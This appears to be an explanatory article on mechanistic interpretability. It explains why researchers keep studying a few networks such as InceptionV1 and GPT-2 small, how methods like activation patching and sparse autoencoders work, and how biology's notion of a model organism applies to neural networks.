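# Choosing model organisms for neural network interpretability

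## Neural networks, their parts and the ways researchers look inside them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers write a training procedure that changes the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs score well on many examples. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Training produces a file of millions or billions of numbers, with no explanation of what any of them is for.

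Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out what a network learned by studying the computation inside it, not just its answers. The work is slow, and researchers have done most of the detailed work on a few small or standard networks, including InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google; GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019; the Pythia language models from the nonprofit EleutherAI; and toy networks small enough to work through almost completely. Researchers call such networks model organisms, a term borrowed from biology. A model organism is a normally trained network that many researchers study in depth, in the hope that what they learn holds for other networks too.

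### Neurons, layers, weights and activations

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

A common choice of *f* turns any negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Suppose the two inputs are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, with a weight of +1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. The output is large when the left pixel is bright and the right one is dark, and zero when the two match, so this neuron detects one kind of edge.

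Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the inputs to the next. Researchers call these intermediate outputs activations. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations vary with the input. In most of the experiments described below, researchers record or change activations.

Training starts from random weights and usually goes through the examples in a random order. A random seed is a number that fixes these random choices, so two runs with the same design and data but different seeds end with different weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, for instance after step 1,000 of 100,000. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to see when an ability appeared.

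InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Each neuron in its first layer takes input from a small patch of the picture, and the network applies the same weights at every patch, so an edge detector works anywhere in the picture. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones over wider areas. Barez and colleagues trace the modern study of such networks to 2014 work on AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. That work found edge detectors in the early layers and responses to increasingly complex patterns in later ones.

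### Transformers

Most language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that might come next. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 small with the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which is 14 tokens long, counting the comma. The sensible next token is "Mary".

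Inside GPT-2 small each token becomes a list of 768 numbers, which at the start encodes the token and its place in the sentence. The network carries one such list per position through all of its 12 layers. This running list is the residual stream. A layer does not overwrite it. The layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

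The final stream is a sum, so researchers can measure how much each component added to it. This is a large part of why transformers suit this kind of study.

The attention part of a layer moves information from one position in the text to another. It consists of attention heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small and 144 in total. For each position, a head computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into shares that add up to 1, and adds a blend of the values, weighted by those shares, to the current position. At the final "to" of the example sentence, a few heads in the later layers copy the correct name into the stream. Wang and colleagues measured that these heads give that name an average share of 0.59.

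The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part consists of ordinary neurons and transforms the information at each position separately. A convolutional network has no counterpart to the attention head. Its wiring fixes which region of the image can affect a given neuron, whereas an attention head can draw on any earlier word, and the text determines which.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular pattern across many numbers. An image network can have a feature for a curve tilted at a particular angle, and a language model can have one for text about pets.

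A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda gives the example of the induction circuit, which has two attention heads. The first records at each token which token came before it, and the second uses that record to continue a repeated phrase, so that after "Harry Potter" has appeared once, a later "Harry" raises the score of "Potter". Wang and colleagues build their circuits out of attention heads, while the earlier work on image networks used features, which are finer-grained.

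Some features can be found in single neurons. InceptionV1, for example, has separate neurons for curves at different angles. But many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. For example, a layer of two neurons can hold three features if it assigns them directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, the reading along each of the other two directions is −0.5, which the next layer can cut to zero. When two features are present together, each reads at only half strength, so the arrangement works well only if the features seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

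### What researchers measure

Before examining the network's parts, researchers need to measure how well it does on the two-name sentence. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each one and divides each result by their sum. The usual measure is the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means the network gives the right name, "Mary", a higher probability than "John".

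TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library that many researchers in the field use, runs GPT-2 small on a close variant of the sentence. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and "John" gets 15.35. The difference of 2.74 makes "Mary" about 15 times as likely as "John", with probabilities of 70% and 4.5%.

The probability of "Mary" alone mixes several abilities together. The sentence could also continue with "the" or "them", so a component that affects whether a name comes next would change that probability even if it had no effect on which name. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's removes whatever raises both equally. The difference still includes a bias of about one logit towards "John" over "Mary", which GPT-2 small has regardless of the sentence, so the tutorial runs each sentence twice, with the names' roles swapped, and averages the results. *Towards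 Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference because it can expose components that push against the right answer.

The choice of measure changes how good the network looks. Over 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested whether the first word GPT-2 small produced was exactly the right name, and it was for 79.7% of their 300 sentences. The two studies used different sentences as well as different tests. A reasonable continuation that starts with "the" counts as a failure in the second study but doesn't affect the results of the first.

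### Ablation

The oldest tool is ablation, in which researchers remove or neutralise a component, run the same sentence again, and see what the network can no longer do. If the logit difference falls sharply without a certain head, that head was contributing to the task.

It is hard to decide what "removing" a head should mean. The simplest option is to set its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output as a baseline. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method, so they switched to mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences. This erases only the information that varies between those sentences. If every reference sentence contains a repeated name, the average still indicates that some name occurred twice, which is the information the network uses. Wang and colleagues therefore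 averaged over sentences with three different names.

Ablation can also understate a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the main attention heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is more selective. Instead of erasing an activation, the researcher copies in the activation that the same component had on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, breaks the method into three runs of the network, and for the two-name sentence they go like this:

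1. Run the original sentence, in which John gives the drink, and save all the activations. The right answer is "Mary".
2. Run an altered sentence in which Mary gives the drink. Only one token has changed, and now the right answer is "John".
3. Run the altered sentence again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the saved one from the first run. Then see how far the answer moves back towards "Mary".

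In the TransformerLens tutorial the average logit difference, always counted in favour of the original answer, is +3.55 on the original sentences and −3.55 on the altered ones. The tutorial puts each patched run on a scale between those two:

recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer. A patched run with a logit difference of zero would score 0.5. The tutorial patches the residual stream one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only the position of the second "John" matters, and patching there recovers nearly everything. Around layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0), the effect moves to the final "to". Other positions make almost no difference. So the network detects the repeated name where it occurs and later moves that information to the position where it produces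 the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the direction of copying matters. Copying an activation from the original run into the altered one tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can give different results. If a later component works only when A and B are both intact, damaging A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. If A and B are substitutes, like the heads that took over the copying, restoring either one is enough, and damaging only one has no effect.

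Patching also finds only the components that handle the difference between the two sentences. Both sentences are in English and both call for a name, so patching doesn't find the parts of GPT-2 small that deal with those shared features. To find them, a researcher has to choose a different pair of sentences.

### Sparse autoencoders

Ablation and patching show where something happens but not what the activations there represent. If features share neurons, reading the neurons one by one will not settle it. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that researchers train, after the fact, on the activations of the network under study. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary of candidate features. The dictionary that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used for GPT-2 small has 24,576 items for a stream of 768 numbers. In the standard version, training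 minimises

(reconstruction error)² + *λ* × (total activity of the dictionary items)

where the first term keeps the sum close to the original activations and the second keeps most items at zero. A larger *λ* gives fewer active items and a rougher copy. To guess what an item stands for, people or other language models read the passages on which it is most active.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to the two-name task. Wang and colleagues had shown that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but could not specify what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues removed one layer's dictionary items one at a time and recorded the change in logit difference. Three items stood out, and whether each was active on a repeated name depended on whether the name first appeared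 before or after the word "and". They then checked this by patching, without the autoencoder. Activations from sentences with other names and extra filler text, but the same arrangement around "and", preserved 93% of the logit difference, while activations from sentences that only replaced "and" with "alongside" preserved 43%. The 43% result would be hard to explain if the signal were just "first name" or "second name".

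That check matters because a dictionary item with a plausible label can mislead. Moghadasi and Ghaderi looked for items that were more active when GPT-2 small failed the task. The strongest was labelled "cryptographic keys" and was active on the sentences in which someone hands over "the keys". The network failed on 93.3% of those sentences, against 7.5% for other objects. The item does not explain these failures, even though its label suggests that the network confuses house keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names. Removing it did not improve accuracy on those sentences, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%, and it came out strongest in only one of five random draws of the prompts.

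### Why depth is costly

For the 14-token sentence, one sweep over every layer and position takes 168 patched runs, and a sweep over the heads takes another 144. A computer finishes these quickly, but the work researchers do between sweeps is slow. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a loop in which researchers inspect activations, guess which components matter, intervene, measure the effect and revise the guess until a small, stable set remains. This procedure is laborious, depends on subjective choices about what to test, and does not scale to the thousands of connections in even a moderately sized model. Programs now automate part of the search, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the 2022 study of the two-name task as the standard for tracing a circuit by hand.

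That study had five authors and covered one narrow behaviour in a network of 124 million weights. They mostly did not examine the MLP layers, and they lacked time for some of the checks they wanted to run. Another team explained the position signal two years later.

Follow-up work on the same network takes far less effort. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran their 300 sentences through GPT-2 small on a laptop in about ten minutes, because other people had already written the software, trained the dictionary, labelled its items and mapped the relevant heads. On a less studied network of the same size, they would have had to do much of that themselves. Researchers with a new question therefore have a practical reason to study GPT-2 small again, whether or not it resembles the networks their question is about.

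## What biologists mean by a model organism, and how the term applies to networks

Biologists also keep returning to species that others have already studied. They have debated this habit for longer than interpretability researchers have, and they have more precise terms for it.

### How a few species became standard

In the late 1600s Marcello Malpighi used frogs as simpler stand-ins for mammals when he studied the lungs. Standardised animals came much later. In 1906 the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia standardised its laboratory rats, reducing the variation between them so that researchers could reproduce each other's results more easily. Geneticists developed the mouse and the fruit fly as laboratory animals in the same period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), early fly researchers mostly compared *Drosophila melanogaster* with closely related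 flies. The species became a model for distant species only with the rise of molecular biology in the 1950s.

The term "model organism" is more recent than the practice. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, searched the scientific literature and found that the term was not in common use even in the late 1980s. It spread with genome sequencing. A 1990 US government report on the Human Genome Project featured a short list of nonhuman species: the bacterium *E. coli*, a yeast, the fruit fly, a roundworm and the mouse. In 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, published an official list of eight model organisms, which had grown to thirteen by 2007.

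Being on the list helped researchers win grants. An internal NIH study, made public in 2016, found that projects on model organisms were funded at a higher rate than applications overall. Many scientists proposed their own species as model organisms, and critics complained that biologists were neglecting the rest of the tree of life. The evidence on neglect is mixed. Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen (2014) found that the share of papers in the journal *Genetics* on species other than model organisms had fallen sharply since 1960. By 2010 those papers made up a quarter of the total but accounted for three quarters of the species diversity. Peirson and colleagues (2017) looked at 817,239 publications across biomedical research and found the opposite trend, with the share using model organisms falling from 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s.

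### Experimental organisms, model organisms and Krogh organisms

An experimental organism is any organism that scientists experiment on. The developmental biologist Scott Gilbert studies red-eared terrapins because they turn soft tissue into bone when they grow their shells. He has called them a "horrible system to use" for anyone who needs research material on a given day. His research can succeed even if the results hold only for turtles.

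Ankeny and Leonelli reserve "model organism" for a small subset of these species, which they identify using two concepts. Representational scope is the range of other organisms to which researchers expect to extend their results. The representational target is the phenomenon they are investigating. When a physiologist uses a frog to find out how mammals breathe, the representational target is respiration and the scope is mammals. (Below, "target" on its own has its more usual meaning of what researchers ultimately want to learn about, such as the human body or a class of networks.) For a model organism, both are broad. Researchers expect much of what they find in the fly to hold for many other animals, including humans, and they study the whole fly, so that they can combine results about its genes, development and physiology.

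A model organism also needs a community with shared resources. Fly and worm researchers work on standard laboratory-bred strains, which they call "wild type". Stock centres supply these strains, databases such as FlyBase and WormBase collect the results, and researchers expect one another to share data and materials almost immediately. Ankeny and Leonelli observe that "worm people" hold annual meetings and "pigeon people" do not. They later named this arrangement a repertoire, which includes the organism's own advantages, such as a short life cycle, and the community's databases, skills, leaders and long-term funding. Ankeny and Leonelli do not count flatworms or axolotls as model organisms, despite their wide use, because their repertoires are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the term more broadly. Any organism that stands in for another is a "minimal" model organism,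 and one with wide scope and shared resources is a "complex" model organism.

A Krogh organism is one that researchers pick because a single trait is unusually easy to study in it. The name comes from the Danish physiologist August Krogh, who wrote in 1929 that for many problems there is some animal on which they are most conveniently studied. The standard example is the squid *Loligo*, which has a nerve fibre so thick that researchers could control the voltage across it and work out how a nerve impulse travels. They chose the squid for this fibre, not for its resemblance to other animals. *'Extreme' organisms and the problem of generalization* (Green, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018) argues that how widely the findings from such work apply is an open question, which researchers answer afterwards by comparing species.

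A finding in one species may or may not hold in others. Krogh and his teacher Christian Bohr studied breathing in a tortoise because its windpipe forks high in the neck, which let them measure each lung separately. That work and experiments on frogs helped to show that gases cross the lung by diffusion alone, and the result held for other species. Ball pythons shrink their intestines to a third of full size between meals and rebuild them very fast, and researchers hoped to learn something useful for patients whose digestion fails after long starvation. But the pythons keep nearly all their gut cells and inflate or deflate them by moving droplets of fat, which, as far as anyone knows, only snakes do. Mammals shrink the gut by killing cells and restore it by growing new ones.

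The biologist Jessica Bolker distinguishes surrogates from exemplars. A surrogate substitutes for one target, as a rat does for a human patient in a drug trial, and it has to respond to the treatment as the patient would. An exemplar represents a class, as the zebrafish does for vertebrate embryos, so researchers have to ask whether the class is uniform enough for any one member to represent it.

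### What justifies the step from one species to another

Suppose a biologist works out how roundworm cells destroy themselves in an orderly way and concludes that human cells do something similar. Philosophers disagree about what justifies this conclusion.

Ankeny and Leonelli hold that the worm represents other animals, somewhat as a map represents a town. The biologist has to supply the equivalent of the map's key by saying which parts of the worm correspond to which parts of a human. Lorenzo Sartori, who develops this view, argues that a general belief that worms are good models of animals is too coarse a key to support any particular claim, and that each claim needs its own detailed mapping. If he is right, a long record of successes with worms does not by itself justify the next inference.

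Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie reply that the biologist treats the worm as a specimen and extrapolates from a sample to a population. Background knowledge justifies the extrapolation, above all the knowledge that worms and humans have a common ancestor and that evolution has conserved many mechanisms since. One problem is that the species biologists favour are unrepresentative. Ankeny and Leonelli note that the roundworm and the fruit fly are both highly specialised, with genes that often differ considerably from their mammalian counterparts.

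Marcel Weber emphasizes intervention. Inbreeding and genetic engineering give biologists an animal, such as a worm, in which they can change one thing and see what follows, so the animal is an instrument for finding causes. This explains very well why biologists should trust their conclusions about worms, but less well why they should extend them to humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about accounts that leave out representation altogether.

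The most recent proposal, by Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2025), is a compromise in which the model consists only of the parts of the worm that the biologist has picked out and interpreted, here the machinery of cell death. She compares that machinery with human cells and can ignore the rest of the worm.

### Networks without a common ancestor

Common descent explains why two species might share a mechanism, since both could have inherited it. It also gives biologists a rough guide to how far to trust an extrapolation, since close relatives tend to be more alike. Two networks that started from different random weights have inherited nothing from each other. But when a company makes a chat assistant by training an existing network further, the assistant starts with the old network's weights, which is descent in a fairly literal sense. GPT-2 small has no such connection with today's frontier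 models (the most capable AI models).

Separately trained networks can share training conditions, some of which are better substitutes for common descent than others. Architecture is the easiest to defend. Every standard transformer has attention heads that add their results to a residual stream, so any transformer with at least two layers has the parts for an induction circuit, the pair of heads that continues a repeated phrase. InceptionV1 has no attention heads, so it cannot contain this circuit. Architecture determines only what a network could learn, and the training data and objective (the score that training is designed to improve) narrow this down. Text is full of repeated names and phrases, so a network trained to predict the next token does better if it can copy them. This argument applies to most language models in their first stage of training, but it is weaker for chat models,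 which developers train further with other objectives.

The last shared condition is the optimiser, the rule by which training adjusts the weights. Researchers have the least evidence about this condition. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), a summary of discussions among researchers from several AI companies, suggests that the optimiser's biases might make some circuits more likely than others, but leaves this as a question for theorists.

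All four are reasons to expect convergence, in which separate networks arrive at the same solution because they face the same problem. Biologists know of striking cases. Green and colleagues describe how bats and whales navigate with very similar sound signals, although their difference in size should give them different frequencies. Both have to balance the same opposing physical constraints. A shared constraint can also leave several solutions open. All breathing animals are subject to Fick's law, under which the rate of diffusion is proportional to

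surface area × difference in concentration

and some meet its demands with lungs and others with gills. The python's gut is a more worrying case for anyone who extrapolates. Snakes and mammals have the same problem and a common vertebrate ancestor as well, and they still solve it differently.

When two networks are trained in similar ways, researchers who find a mechanism in one have good reason to look for it in the other, but much less reason to assume it is there. Checking properly takes a lot of work, which using a model organism was meant to save.

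The philosophers' accounts also differ in how well they apply to networks. Levy and Currie's account requires a population. A hundred networks trained with the same recipe but different random seeds form a population in a clear sense, and any one of them is a fair sample. GPT-2 small is a sample of what OpenAI's 2019 recipe could have produced. Because it is not a random sample of language models in general, statistics alone cannot justify extending a result from it to other models.

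Weber's account suits networks very well up to a point. A researcher can overwrite one activation and hold everything else exactly constant, which no one can do with a mouse. Conjecture concludes that interpretability researchers should hold themselves to much higher standards of evidence than biologists do. But even a perfect experiment on GPT-2 small only shows what causes what in that model, not whether other models work the same way.

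Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda come closest to describing what interpretability researchers do. Wang and colleagues explain the two-name task with a circuit, a short list of heads with a role for each. To check whether the explanation holds in another network, a researcher looks for that circuit and ignores the rest of the network. Sartori's demand for a detailed key applies here too. "The ninth head of the ninth layer" identifies a head in one particular network. It doesn't help researchers find the corresponding head in a network with eighty layers, so they have to search by what the head does, such as copying a name to the end of the sentence. Two teams may disagree about how similar two heads must be to count as the same.

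### Three networks under the biologists' terms

InceptionV1 is fairly close to being a model organism for image classifiers. Researchers have studied many kinds of detectors in it, from those for edges and curves to those for whole objects. They hoped the results would hold for image classifiers generally, which made it an exemplar in Bolker's terms.

A network trained to do modular addition is better described as a Krogh organism. Modular addition is clock arithmetic, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned to do such sums with a Fourier transform, handling the numbers as waves. A person might add and carry instead, and researchers understood the network's method only in retrospect. They can analyse such a network because a small network with a single task is likely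 to learn a cleaner algorithm than a large one with many. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the less flattering term "streetlight interpretability" for work on easy cases, recalling the joke about a man who looks for his keys where the light is good.

The squid's giant nerve fibre evolved because it was useful to squid, and other animals also need nerves. But in the modular-addition work, researchers made up both the network and its problem. They first have to ask whether other networks have that problem, and then whether those networks solve it in the same way.

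GPT-2 small comes closest to being a model organism in Ankeny and Leonelli's full sense. Researchers use it to study many phenomena, hope their results hold for transformer language models in general, and have built something like a repertoire of shared software, ready-made feature dictionaries and published circuits. They also build on each other's results, as Kissane and colleagues did with Wang and colleagues' circuit.

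GPT-2 small is almost too uniform as a standard strain, because everyone who downloads it gets exactly the same weights. Biologists have learned that a highly standardised animal can be less representative of the animals they care about, and some medical researchers now deliberately expose laboratory mice to microbes again. Even so, a strain of mice includes many individuals, whereas GPT-2 small is one individual copied many times, so running more experiments on it does not increase the number of individuals studied.

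A network can also belong to different categories in different studies, as an organism can, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Wang and colleagues chose the two-name task partly for its convenience, and in that respect they used GPT-2 small as a Krogh organism. A team that tests a tool on GPT-2 small before applying it to a particular larger model is using GPT-2 small as a surrogate.

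M. Hardalupas has argued that deep neural networks in general are closer to Krogh organisms than to model organisms. The argument, from a 2021 doctoral thesis cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns a different use of networks. Some cognitive scientists use artificial agents as stand-ins for animal or human minds, giving them tests normally given to animals, such as finding a way through a maze or remembering that a hidden object still exists. Hardalupas objects that these scientists have no principled basis for extending the results to any definite class of organisms. Networks and animals share no evolutionary history, and engineers often build a function into a network quite differently from how a brain performs it.

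The objection is much weaker when the target is another network. GPT-2 small and a larger transformer have the same kinds of parts, and both were trained on text. But Hardalupas's underlying demand still applies. Someone who calls GPT-2 small a model organism should be able to say which networks it is a model of, and why it is a model of those networks in particular.

### The search for a fruit fly

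Interpretability researchers adopted the comparison with biology before they had agreed on an organism. In a November 2022 summary that drew on discussions with people at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Redwood Research, Conjecture's researchers asked what the field's *Drosophila* and mouse should be. They argued that biologists study flies because so many others already have, which makes it easier to build on earlier work and develop better tools, and not because flies are especially fascinating. They thought that InceptionV1 had filled this role for image classifiers and that no network yet did so for transformers. They recommended choosing carefully and suggested criteria that included a convenient size and a training process others could repeat.

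More than two years later Sharkey and colleagues, a group of about thirty researchers from many of the field's main organisations, asked the same question and reported that there was still no consensus. They judged that GPT-2 and modular-addition networks, which many people were studying by then, each met only some of the criteria. They argued for having model organisms mainly because many groups studying the same network can test each other's explanations, which is especially useful in a field where convincing explanations have repeatedly turned out to be false. They also warned that researchers may collect true statements about a network that are of no practical use, and that work on small toy networks may favour methods that fail on the large models whose safety is in question.

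The term "model organism" has become less clear because AI safety researchers now also use it for a network they have deliberately trained to misbehave, which is more like a mouse bred to develop tumours.

Biologists did not agree on model organisms by comparing candidates against a list of criteria. Most of the species on the NIH list had been in laboratories for decades, and by 2000 the largest research communities had strains, databases and funding that newcomers could not easily match. Ankeny and Leonelli report that researchers who work on thale cress, the standard plant, call the original choice "fortunate" because several of its advantages were discovered only later. GPT-2 small is becoming established in interpretability research in much the same way.

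## The networks most often studied, and why each was picked

Researchers have done most of their detailed work on the networks in this table. What a network's makers released matters as much as its size, because it limits the experiments others can run.

| Network | Maker and year | Weights | Layers | Released besides the final weights | Main attraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | Google, 2014 | about 7 million | 22 | public training images | early layers are easy to trace back to the pixels |
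| Toy transformers | Anthropic and others, from 2021 | varies | 1–2 | varies | small enough to write out almost in full |
| GPT-2 small | OpenAI, 2019 | 124 million | 12 | code to run it | runs on a laptop, with much earlier work to build on |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, 2023 | 14 million to 12 billion | 6–36 | data, data order, training code, checkpoints | controlled comparisons across size and training time |
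| Gemma 2 | Google, 2024 | 2.6, 9 and 27 billion | 26, 42 and 46 | Gemma Scope | ready-made sparse autoencoders |
| Gemma 3 | Google, 2025 | 270 million to 27 billion | 18–62 | Gemma Scope 2 | the same, plus tools for tracing circuits |

### InceptionV1 and its curve detectors

Google built InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, to sort photographs into a thousand categories, and trained it on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled pictures. In 2020 a group at OpenAI began publishing the Circuits project, a series of articles about the network. They started with the first five layers, which are close enough to the input for a researcher to trace a neuron's behaviour back to the pixels.

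In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one layer of an image network. They expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They chose curves because researchers disagreed about whether neurons represent anything a person could name, but nearly everyone accepted that the first layer of an image network detects edges. Curves are only a modest step beyond edges, and they are easy to draw artificially.

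Most of the manual work was on a single neuron, number 379. Several tests suggest that it detects curves rather than clocks, although many of the photographs that excite it most show clocks. When the researchers had a computer generate the image that excites the neuron most, the result was a curve. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the neuron's activations, and the strong activations matched the patches labelled as curves. Drawn curves also excited the neuron, raising its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Each of the ten neurons responds most to curves at its own orientation, and its response weakens as the curve turns towards the next neuron's orientation.

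The evidence is weaker for low activations. The neuron is active in 11% of cases, mostly slightly. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. They attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, because visualising what had activated the neuron often showed a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. Their explanation is plausible, but it uses one of their own methods to overrule the hand labels that were supposed to be an independent check.

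*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes a more demanding test, building the detectors from scratch. The group first worked out how the layers fit together. Edge detectors feed line detectors and early detectors of small curves, which feed the full curve detectors. A curve detector has positive weights from the detectors of lines that run along its curve. All ten curve detectors follow the same pattern, rotated, so understanding one explains most of the others. One of the researchers then wrote a small program that filled in about 50,000 weights without consulting the originals. Over a range of radii and orientations, the handmade neurons responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones do, although they handled colour and texture less well. A wrong account of the mechanism would probably not have produced a working detector, but the match on simple drawings doesn't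 show what else the original weights do.

The ten neurons, the most carefully studied family in the network, also left gaps in the range of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues thought that neurons responding to two different curves helped fill them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found additional curve detectors in the gaps, which nobody had seen by examining neurons one at a time.

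### Toy transformers

A transformer with one layer and no MLP is simple enough to write out as a sum. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). If one leaves out a rescaling step, the scores for the next token are

scores = direct path + head 1 + head 2 + …

The direct path depends only on the current token, so it acts as a table of which token tends to follow which. Each head adds a contribution that depends on the current token and an earlier one. The QK matrix sets how much attention the current token pays to the earlier one, and the OV matrix sets which next tokens the earlier one makes more likely. Because the network does no other computation, researchers can multiply the matrices out and read off what each head has learned. For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" raise the score of "mind", while "keep"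 and "at" raise the score of "bay".

The OV matrix acts only on the earlier token, so a head that uses "keep" to make both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make the mistakes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Few explanations of larger networks are precise enough to predict an error from the weights.

With a second layer, heads can use the output of earlier heads. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in such a network, and Wang and colleagues later found that GPT-2 small uses them too. Adding an MLP makes the sum much harder to interpret, because the neurons apply a fixed nonlinear function whose output can't be split into a separate term for each input. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, therefore tested sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with an MLP of 512 neurons. They split the MLP's activations into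 more than 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences.

Unlike the clock-arithmetic network, toy transformers learn from ordinary text, and researchers can change one part of the design and retrain them with little compute. But a one-layer transformer writes very poor English and lacks many of the abilities that people want to explain.

### GPT-2 small

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the small version in February. The largest, with 1.5 billion weights, followed in November, according to Sebastian Raschka's guide to language-model architectures. All versions read up to 1,024 tokens at a time. OpenAI trained them on the text of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it has never published that dataset or any checkpoints from partway through training. Papers give the small model's size as either 117 or 124 million weights, because OpenAI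 initially miscounted and reported the lower figure.

GPT-2 small suits researchers because it is tiny by current standards and still does a few language tasks well. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, measured how often four models produced the right answer:

| Task | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | Gemma 2 (2 billion) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
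|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-name sentences | 92% | 99% | 83% | 71% |
| Simple multiple choice | 6% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Addition | 0% | 37% | 65% | 96% |
| Easy school science | 3% | 73% | 79% | 93% |

GPT-2 small fails nearly all of the simple multiple-choice questions, even though they state the answer outright ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). Researchers have little reason to look for the mechanism behind an ability that a network lacks, so choosing GPT-2 small leaves them few tasks to study. The two-name sentences are the most prominent of these, and Mueller and colleagues count them among the most studied tasks in the field.

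### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The two-name task is formally called indirect object identification. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A simple procedure solves all of them: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

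Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, while path patching changes it only along a chosen route, such as from one head straight to the logits. This separates the head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, where no name is the right answer. Once they had found the heads that write the answer, they looked for the heads that influence those, and so on back to the names.

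The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Nine of the heads, in three classes, detect the repeated name. At the second "John", *duplicate-token heads* attend to the first "John" and pass on its position. *Induction heads* get the same information indirectly, from *previous-token heads*, which record at "went" that the token before it was "John".

The four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) work at the final "to". On average, they put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John" and copy the information earlier heads stored there to the end of the sentence. Their output goes into the queries of the three *name-mover heads*, also at "to", and shifts their attention away from "John". This output contains two signals, one for the name itself and one for the position where it first appeared. The position signal has the larger effect.

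The name movers then copy whichever name they attend to, which is now usually "Mary". So the inhibition heads largely determine which name is copied. When Wang and colleagues patched the path from the inhibition heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". To check that the name movers copy, the researchers calculated each one's output if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

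Two *negative name-mover heads* lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this protects the network from overconfident mistakes. The last class is the eight *backup name-mover heads*, which take over the copying when the name-mover heads are ablated.

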